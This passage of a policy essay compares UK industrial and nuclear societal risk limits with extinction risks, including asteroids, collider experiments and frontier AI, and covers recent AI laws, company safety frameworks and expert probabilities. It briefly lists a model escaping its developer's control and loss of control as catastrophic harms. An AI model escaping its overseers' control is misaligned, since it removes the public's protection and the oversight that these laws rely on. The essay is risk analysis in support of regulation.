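| Deaths, N or more | HSE's point, slope -1 | HSE's point, slope -2 | Nuclear BSL, slope -1 | Nuclear BSL, slope -2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 x 10^-5 | 5 x 10^-7 | 1 x 10^-6 | 1 x 10^-7 |
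| 1 million | 1 x 10^-8 | 5 x 10^-13 | 1 x 10^-9 | 1 x 10^-13 |
| 70 million | 1.4 x 10^-10 | 1.0 x 10^-16 | 1.4 x 10^-11 | 2.0 x 10^-17 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 x 10^-12 | 7.8 x 10^-21 | 1.25 x 10^-13 | 1.6 x 10^-21 |

A frequency of 1.25 x 10^-12 pa is once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. It is this low only because a slope of -1 lowers the frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, with no extra caution for larger accidents. Eight billion deaths at that frequency come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills one person once a century.

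A slope of -2 does build in extra caution about larger accidents. If lines of slope -1 and -2 both pass through the BSL, the steeper one sets a frequency limit 80 million times lower for an accident that kills everyone. Surveys of public attitudes are little help in choosing between the two slopes, because few asked about more than 1,000 deaths.

### Why a regulator might extend them

Without an extended line, the UK limits are very lax for the largest catastrophes. By itself, HSE's individual limit for the public would allow an activity with a 1 in 10,000 pa chance of killing everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. The fifty-death point alone would allow a chance of 1 in 5,000 pa. But a regulator that considers a 1 in 4,000 chance a year of killing 50 people intolerable could hardly accept a 1 in 6,000 chance a year of killing everyone.

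Extending the line at a slope of -1 assumes only that the millionth death matters as much as the hundredth. Stopping the line at 1,000 deaths would give no weight to deaths beyond that number, which needs a justification.

A British official body has already applied industrial safety standards to a global catastrophe. The Task Force on potentially hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000), which the science minister set up to advise on asteroids and comets, considered an object one kilometre across that might kill a quarter of the world's population. It concluded that such an impact, even once in 100,000 years, would "significantly exceed a tolerable level" under UK safety standards. Atkinson, who had chaired the Task Force, wrote in *Risks to the Earth from impacts of asteroids and comets* (2001) that a company that "owned" the asteroid would face prosecution for not reducing the risk. He added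 that Sizewell B's original design kept the risk of a meltdown below 1 in 100,000 a year, and that hundreds of millions of dollars were later spent reducing it further.

The Task Force did not give a criterion line in its chapter on risk, but its conclusion depends on one. Each person's risk of death from the impact would be 1 in 400,000 a year, well below HSE's limit. The impact's frequency is 20 times lower than that of the fifty-death point and equal to the BSL of Target 9. The impact is intolerable only if the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

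The next table compares some of the Task Force's estimates with HSE's line at slope -1:

| Size of object | Average deaths | Typical interval (years) | Expected deaths pa | Frequency as a multiple of HSE's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 300 metres | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 300 metres to 1.5 km | 500,000 | 25,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Over 1.5 km | 1.5 billion | 500,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Over 10 km | 6 billion | 100 million | 60 | 6,000 |

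On these estimates, objects one or two kilometres across pose a greater risk than the much rarer ones that could wipe out humanity. But Atkinson puts a person's lifetime risk from all impacts at about 1 in 20,000. Spread over 75 years, that is 1 in 1.5 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable from a factory.

A government can ask what it could reasonably do about the risk from asteroids, even though no regulator can prohibit the hazard. The Task Force gave priority to finding the objects. Astronomers already knew the orbits of over 400 that were more than a kilometre across, and none was likely to hit the Earth within 50 years. About as many remained undiscovered, so the search had removed roughly half the estimated risk for that period. The science minister told Parliament that the government broadly agreed with most of the recommendations (Hansard, 2001). Officials and academics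 then began to analyse impacts explicitly as a societal risk. In *Societal Risk Evaluation Of The Near Earth Object Impact Hazard*, Crowther, Tremayne-Smith and colleagues (2005) found that the risk to the UK from impacts on land was high enough to require a much closer study.

### Why the figures may not stretch that far

HSE doubted whether its criteria were valid even for a burst dam. Its framework concerns risks that people accept for some benefit, and HSE's and ONR's figures both apply to single sites. ONR's Target 9 also gives strange results for a global catastrophe because it counts only deaths in the UK. Human extinction would count as 70 million deaths, and a catastrophe that killed no one in the UK would not count.

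Another problem is that each site gets its own allowance. That suits two chemical plants at opposite ends of the country, which endanger different people, but activities that threaten the whole world all endanger the same eight billion. If 1,000 such activities each used the full allowance on HSE's line, everyone would face a total risk of 1.25 x 10^-9 pa. A global limit would therefore have to cover all sources together, as the transport committee's limit did for a port, and someone would have to divide it among them.

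A line also leaves out benefits, which may include protection from other catastrophes. Atkinson thought nuclear explosives were the only practical way to deflect a large asteroid. Suppose a deflection system removed an extinction risk of 10^-8 pa but created one of 10^-10 pa, perhaps because a government might misuse it. The new risk would be 80 times HSE's line, even though the system would cut the total risk by 99%.

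Experience also could not confirm that an activity met the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a frequency was below 1.25 x 10^-12 pa would take 2.4 trillion years without an accident. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 a year for extinction from natural causes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to record it if we had gone extinct. As with reactors, the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the calculated risk.

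These are good reasons not to use the extended line as a pass mark, but the arithmetic behind it can still help a government decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. An extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year amounts to eight expected deaths a year, so at £2 million a death, removing it is worth £16 million a year. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) describe the risk over 1,000 years by a lower and an upper probability instead of a single precise figure, and ask which combinations should lead society to act.

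### Whether extinction belongs on the same line

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for millions of years.

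A criterion line sets almost the same limit for killing everyone as for killing nearly everyone. On HSE's line, the limit for killing all eight billion people is only 1% lower than the limit for killing 99% of them. On a line with a slope of -2, it is 2% lower.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent made a rough estimate of the number of future lives that would be lost in an extinction. He assumed that ten billion people could live on the Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for 100 years, that makes 10^17 lives. Putting this number into HSE's line reduces the limit for extinction from 1.25 x 10^-12 to 10^-19 pa.

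The estimate depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If other dangers gave humanity a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, its expected future would be about a million years instead of a billion. The loss would then be 10^14 lives, and the limit would be 10^-16 pa.

Future lives also matter for catastrophes that leave survivors. If 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. If the survivors had a 10% chance of never recovering, the expected loss of future lives would be a tenth of the loss from extinction, which is still over a million times the number of immediate deaths. For an analyst who counts future generations, the chance of recovery therefore matters more than the death toll. *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes extinction from *existential risk*, which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential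 that need not kill many people.

Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the accident, as regulators learned from Fukushima and Ladbroke Grove. If a hazard could kill everyone, regulators have to find the weakness before the first full-scale accident, and they may have only smaller failures to guide them.

### The view that only existing people count

The opposing view is that people who are never born lose nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. Kent, who thinks future lives should count as much as present ones, acknowledges this difficulty by asking "a cost to whom?" If only existing people count, extinction is about 1% worse than a catastrophe that kills 99%. It might be less bad in one respect, since it would leave no survivors to grieve.

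This view fits how regulators already count deaths. When HSE estimates that an explosion would kill 50 people, it does not add the children they might have had. Adding future generations when everyone dies means adopting a different measure of harm rather than extending HSE's criterion.

Kent finds some support for counting future lives in the policy of the National Radiological Protection Board, then the government's adviser on radiation. The board held that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. But a policy of protecting whoever is alive in 500 years does not imply that it would be bad if nobody were alive then. Someone could consistently accept the board's policy on nuclear waste and reject Parfit's conclusion.

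People alive today may still care whether their families, languages and unfinished work continue after them. Their disappointment would be a loss to them that a count of deaths would not include.

At £2 million per life, removing a 1 in a billion yearly risk of extinction is worth £16 million a year if only existing people count. If 10^17 future lives also count, it is worth £200 trillion a year, more than the world produces. The ALARP test could then require almost any sacrifice for almost any reduction in risk. A government that wanted to include future lives would need to decide how much weight to give them before it could use the test.

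### Standards that physicists have proposed

The best-documented argument over an acceptable risk of extinction concerned the collider in New York State whose safety studies Ord and his colleagues criticised. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists thought this almost certainly impossible. To avoid relying on theory alone, two groups also used natural collisions to calculate upper bounds on the risk, since these had not destroyed the Moon or made stars explode at an unusual rate.

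One group put the risk over ten years below 2 x 10^-8 and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. The other group first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

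Regulators use the same multiplication to calculate expected deaths, and it is hard to see why it should stop being valid for a large population. But 120 is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true risk may be zero. Kent accepts this but argues that when the bound is the only evidence of safety, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound.

Kent derived his own standard from the radiation board's policy on nuclear waste, which required efforts to reduce the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year. He took this as the acceptable frequency for killing about five people and scaled it to six billion deaths at slope -1, which gives about 10^-15 a year. He concluded that the risk should be well below that, and below 10^-22 a year if future lives count.

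The first step is questionable. The board's figure applied to the people most at risk, who Kent says could number from a few to a few hundred. Starting from 300 people instead of five would make his limit 60 times higher. If the figure is a limit on each person's risk, it does not depend on the group's size, so scaling it by population needs a separate justification.

Other proposals differ enormously:

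| Standard | Acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb test | 3 x 10^-6 for the test |
| "Asteroid test" | 10^-9 pa |
| HSE's point at slope -1 | 1.25 x 10^-12 pa |
| Kent, existing people only | Well below 10^-15 pa |
| Tonn | 10^-20 or less |
| Kent, with future lives | Well below 10^-22 pa |

Compton was a senior physicist on the American bomb project, and some of his colleagues had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview he reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure. The figure still suggests what one senior scientist thought acceptable in wartime. A three-in-a-million risk of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive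 in 1945 amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

Under the asteroid test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. HSE reasons similarly when it compares its limits on individual risk with the risks of road accidents and electric shocks. But people benefit from roads and electricity, and nobody benefits from asteroids. Kent objects that an industry which killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts may also be preventable, in which case they are a poor measure of the risk people must accept.

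*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives an acceptable risk of extinction from three duties: to treat future generations fairly, to let humanity finish its business, and to keep options open for those who follow. Each duty gives a risk of 10^-20 or less. The UK lines at slope -2 give similar results, but only by coincidence, because they multiply the deaths of existing people by a steep aversion factor and don't consider obligations to future people.

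### National hazards in the National Risk Register

The UK government plans for national emergencies without using criterion lines. Its *National Risk Register* gives each hazard a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the likelihood bands, which cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. Converted to yearly frequencies, the five-year bands are:

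| Likelihood score | Chance in five years | Approximate yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 17 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 |

HSE's fifty-death point, both levels of Target 9, and every frequency for a million deaths or more in the table of extended lines fall in the lowest band. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 pa therefore gets the same score as one with a frequency of 1 in a trillion pa.

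The impact scale has a similar limit at the other end. A "moderate" impact, the third level, means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In the 2023 edition of the register, the fifth and highest level began above 1,000 deaths. An emergency that kills 2,000 people therefore gets the same score for deaths as one that kills two million.

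Deaths are also only one part of the impact score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* lists seven kinds of harm, including economic damage and disruption to essential services, and focuses on effects within the UK. The 2026 guide puts a pandemic in the same cell of its matrix as a major loss of drinking water. It rates the impact of both as catastrophic and gives both a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, though a pandemic could kill far more people. COVID-19 killed over 200,000 in the UK.

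The risk of a pandemic is far above HSE's line for intolerable risk. A 5% chance in five years is about 1 in 100 a year, which is 1,000 times the frequency the line allows for 1,000 deaths and 200,000 times the frequency it allows for 200,000 deaths. But the government cannot refuse to permit a pandemic as it can a hazardous site. It uses the register to decide which consequences to prepare for, such as mass casualties or failing water supplies, whatever causes them.

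For that purpose it assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds or water tankers to have ready, but it excludes the rarest and deadliest versions of a hazard before scoring begins, even though they may account for most of its expected deaths. In the asteroid estimates, impacts by objects over 1.5 kilometres across are 2,000 times rarer than those by objects of 50 to 300 metres, but account for 150 times as many expected deaths.

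## What the criteria imply for advanced AI

Three American states have passed laws that define an AI catastrophe partly by its death toll. Their threshold of more than 50 people is almost the same as HSE's. A UK societal risk criterion also needs a frequency, which these laws don't set. The European Union's code of practice lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and their policies mostly describe dangerous abilities instead of probabilities. Researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap, several of which adapt the analysis that nuclear operators use.

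### Fifty deaths in American law

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose AI models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to either of two harms in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

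- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act also sets the number at more than 50 people. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes that law's definition as "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

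Earlier versions had a higher number. A California Assembly committee analysed a draft of SB 53 that referred to more than 100 people, and the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 referred to 100 or more, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). HSE's fifty-death point and ONR's Target 9 also use fifty and 100, apparently by coincidence.

The American threshold is easier to reach than HSE's because it includes serious injuries. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would meet the threshold in California, but HSE would count only the five deaths. The threshold for property damage also covers a cyberattack that kills nobody. If legislators thought the casualty and property damage thresholds represented equally serious harm, they in effect valued each casualty at about $20 million.

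The law uses the words "foreseeable and material" where a UK criterion would give a frequency. Suppose one developer estimates that its model adds a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attack that kills 60 people, and another estimates 1 in a million. The law does not specify which of these risks is tolerable, or whether the second is too small to be "material". For very large accidents, it has the same weakness as HSE's point, because it puts an incident that kills 51 people in the same class as one that kills a billion.

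The definition mainly determines which risks a company must write about. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. But the developer chooses its own thresholds. The Illinois bill also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor checks compliance with the law, so a developer could pass without any outsider deciding that its risk was low enough.

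*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the California and New York laws as part of a shift towards enforceable red lines based on measurable risk. This is only partly right, because the laws specify a measurable harm but not a measurable probability.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code goes further than the American laws because it commits developers who follow it to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and not to proceed if it isn't.

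A developer that signs the code first estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a position on a grid, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The developer then sorts the risk into tiers. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk to the definition. At least one tier must be beyond anything the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what to do about a more capable model.

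The developer must also explain why its tiers keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves after testing or somebody gets around the safeguards. ONR gives its inspectors similar advice about estimates that only just meet a target. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the model again.

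The code's procedure resembles the UK's, but the European Commission has not set a figure like Target 9. ONR sets the frequency in Target 9, and the operator estimates whether its site meets it. Under the code, the developer does both and sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Two developers could therefore follow the code and accept risks that differ by a factor of 1,000.

### What the companies' own policies measure

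AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for abilities that create new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of people killed or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it gives no probability for any specific risk.

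This had not changed much by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds were still largely qualitative or tied to capabilities. They point to phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right danger, but an inspector could not use it to decide how much help is too much.

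The risk from a model depends only partly on its capability. Suppose two models can both help a biologist make a virus more dangerous. One company offers its model to a few vetted laboratories, and another lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second is more likely to contribute to an attack. The companies can use different safeguards, but they cannot show that either set is sufficient without a tolerable frequency for such attacks.

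| Criterion | Size of harm | Tolerable frequency | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's fifty-death point | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 pa | HSE |
| Target 9 (BSL) | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 pa | ONR |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None | Developer |
| EU code | No number | None | Developer |
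| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Developer |

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for giving AI companies limits on risk itself. It proposed that a regulator or company first set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Analysts would then model how an AI system might lead to that harm, and set a capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. The company would use this threshold for everyday decisions because capability is easier to test than risk.

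An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator allows one model to add no more than 1 in 5,000 pa, or 2 x 10^-4, to the frequency of biological attacks that kill 50 or more people:

| Help from the model | Attempts pa | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks pa | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 x 10^-4 | |
| Limited | 10 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 x 10^-4 | 1 x 10^-4 |
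| Expert | 15 | 8 in 100,000 | 1.2 x 10^-3 | 1.1 x 10^-3 |

A model that gives limited help is within the limit, but one that gives expert help exceeds it more than fivefold, so the capability threshold belongs somewhere between the two. The table also shows that safeguards would have to prevent at least 82% of the increase in risk before the company could release the expert model.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets its risk limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They add that it can apply the same limit to biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas a separate capability threshold for each may allow very different levels of risk without anybody noticing. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a limit to settle a decision by itself, and warn that a company would have a motive to produce a low estimate.

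They did not propose a frequency, and regulators elsewhere differ widely. In a survey they cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year. The upper limits differ just as much. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 10^-4 per year, the same as the 1991 Canvey line at 1,000 deaths, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations is 10^-9.

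Whoever sets the limit must also decide which risks it covers. The American regulator of rocket launches once had separate limits of 3 x 10^-5 for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with one limit of 1 x 10^-4 for all three. If a government set separate AI limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each limit would have to be stricter than the limit for the total.

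Writers on AI sometimes cite the wrong UK criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), in discussing how to set criteria for AI, quotes the UK nuclear limits on the risk to one person, which are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. Target 9 is a closer comparison for an event that could kill thousands of people at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) does distinguish individual from societal risk when it argues that AI safety frameworks fail to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"

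### Adapting nuclear risk analysis

Testing an AI system against a risk criterion would need something like a PSA. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes one. An assessor starts with a list of the system's capabilities and knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces how these could combine to cause harm, working forwards from the system's capabilities and backwards from the harm. The assessor assigns each path a likelihood band and a severity band, often a factor of ten wide, and the method combines the results into a report card. The method does not specify how much risk is too much, because decision-makers are supposed to supply separate acceptance criteria.

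In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published a more numerical method, which Jackson and colleagues describe. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios and split each one into the frequency of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the resulting harm. They estimate these without AI and then with it, using test scores and expert judgement to work out how much difference a model makes. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk in several ways, including by letting less skilled people attack and letting each attacker do more.

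Jackson's group proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They wanted to use it to calculate the chance that a cyber threat crosses a set limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A simple network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods in response to an attack.

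*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive a common limit from the companies' different policies. For misuse, it measures risk as expected harm, the same kind of total that Evans and Verlander preferred to criterion lines. This makes different risks easy to compare, but a limit on expected deaths alone would treat a yearly attack that kills one person as being as serious as an attack that kills a million people once in a million years. The paper finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. This is a serious gap, because biological attacks are one of the more likely ways for AI to contribute to very large numbers of deaths.

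### Expert probabilities beside the UK figures

Several groups have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Among those asked about the next 100 years, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. All of these answers predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

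*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, gives much higher numbers. It takes a 75% probability of catastrophe for an 18-month period of very rapid AI progress from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also reports a lower case of 25%. The paper calls these scenario inputs, not estimates of catastrophe risk, so they are weaker evidence than a survey.

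To compare such totals with the UK figures, an analyst has to convert them to yearly probabilities. If the chance is the same every year, a total probability of P over T years becomes

yearly probability = 1 - (1 - P)^(1/T)

| Source of the probability | Total | Yearly probability | Multiple of HSE's fifty-death point | Multiple of Target 9's BSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% in 100 years | 5.1 x 10^-4 | 2.6 | 51 |
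| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% in 78 years | 3.9 x 10^-4 | 2.0 | 39 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% in 78 years | 4.9 x 10^-5 | 0.24 | 4.9 |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, upper case | 75% in 18 months | 0.60 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, lower case | 25% in 18 months | 0.17 | 870 | 17,000 |

The comparison assumes that each outcome would kill enough people for the criteria to apply. Extinction would, but the 2023 survey also covered a loss of power, which need not kill anyone, and the 2026 paper's list of inputs includes no death toll for its "catastrophe".

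The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. If nearly all of the researchers' 5% fell within a single decade, the yearly chance would be about ten times higher in that decade and close to zero in the others. HSE and ONR could use yearly figures because a chemical works or a reactor poses a fairly steady risk for decades.

### Whether the gap is too large to explain away

HSE's line, extended at slope -1 to eight billion deaths, allows 1.25 x 10^-12 pa. The superforecasters' probability that everyone dies is about 40 million times higher. The surveys' probabilities in the table are not far from the UK figures, and the superforecasters' is below HSE's fifty-death point and only five times the BSL. But those two limits are for accidents that kill at least 50 and 100 people respectively.

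People who think AI development is intolerably risky can argue that no adjustment will close a gap that wide. Even if ten developers shared the risk equally and the superforecasters were too pessimistic by a factor of 100, each developer's share would be 4.9 x 10^-8 pa, which is 39,000 times the extended line. For the total risk to meet the line, an expert would have to believe that the chance of extinction from AI over the next century is less than 1 in 8 billion.

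However, the same two adjustments bring each developer's figure below even the BSO of Target 9. Most of the gap therefore comes from extending the line rather than from the experts' probabilities. Anyone who rejects the extended line as a pass mark because no evidence could ever show that an activity met it would need another reason to call the risk intolerable.

The risks can be compared by expected deaths. At 4.9 x 10^-8 pa, a developer's share of the risk averages about 390 deaths a year, compared with 0.01 for a plant whose only possible accident sits on HSE's line. This comparison requires no view about how much worse it is for people to die together, and no threshold of one in a trillion. But it treats the adjusted forecast as a real probability, and the true risk could be far lower.

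The higher probabilities would exceed HSE's limit even without extending the line beyond fifty deaths. HSE's fifty-death point allows a total chance of about 0.03% over 18 months, while the lower case in the 2026 paper is 25%. The paper also considers having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government cap it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Even spread over ten years, 40% would be 200 times what HSE's point allows. These figures are assumptions in a scenario, so they show only what would follow if people who believe the risk is this high are right. If they were sound estimates, small differences between AI and a chemical works would not matter.

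### Where AI does not fit the criteria

HSE and ONR apply their figures to individual sites, but an AI model trained in California can help an attacker anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring the increase in risk that each model causes, but that increase depends on which other models are available. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models, and together these raise the frequency of attacks that kill 50 or more people by 4 in 10,000 pa. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing, even though the total is twice HSE's limit. A single limit for all developers would avoid this problem, but some authority would have to divide it among companies in several countries.

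Misuse is harder to model than accidental failure because attackers can choose the most harmful moment and look for the weakest safeguard. The frequency of attacks also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which AI companies mostly don't know. Governments have some intelligence on this, but the companies know more about what their models can do.

Analysts of nuclear plants can at least measure how often pumps and generators fail. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers cannot break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and that the model's behaviour changes whenever the developer retrains it. They compare such a model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Analysts will not soon be able to estimate the risk from records of past harm instead. Reports of cyberattacks often omit whether the attacker used AI, and as more attackers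 use it, analysts will lose the record of attacks without AI that they need for comparison.

An expert's opinion is also a different kind of evidence from a PSA. When the seven teams in ASSURANCE disagreed about an ammonia store, the organisers could trace some of the disagreement to the assumed length of a pipe. Nobody can trace a survey answer of 5% to an assumption like that. The estimates from the groups of AI experts differ by less than those teams' estimates did, but the teams had all visited the same plant, while the AI experts were imagining systems that nobody had built.

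Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody can easily steer the final estimate. This makes the estimate easier to check, but the probabilities are multiplied together, so errors in the same direction compound. If five assessors each give a probability twice as high as it should be, the result is 32 times too high.

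A regulator that cannot estimate the frequency of an accident has no more reason to assume that it is below the limit than above it. ONR requires an operator to show that its reactor is safe before running it. The EU code partly does the same by making developers justify their decisions, but it lets them choose the standard they must meet.

The benefits of AI are disputed as well. HSE's upper limits apply whatever the benefits, but HSE set them for industries whose benefits were limited and fairly familiar. An AI system that helped to prevent pandemics might save more lives than it put at risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used airline revenues as a guide to derive a tolerable number of deaths for a given economic benefit, but doubt that this method would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

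A government could still decide that the benefits justify the risk, as ministers did at Canvey. Islanders who objected could at least press ministers who answered to their own Parliament, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would endanger have no vote in the countries where the leading developers work.
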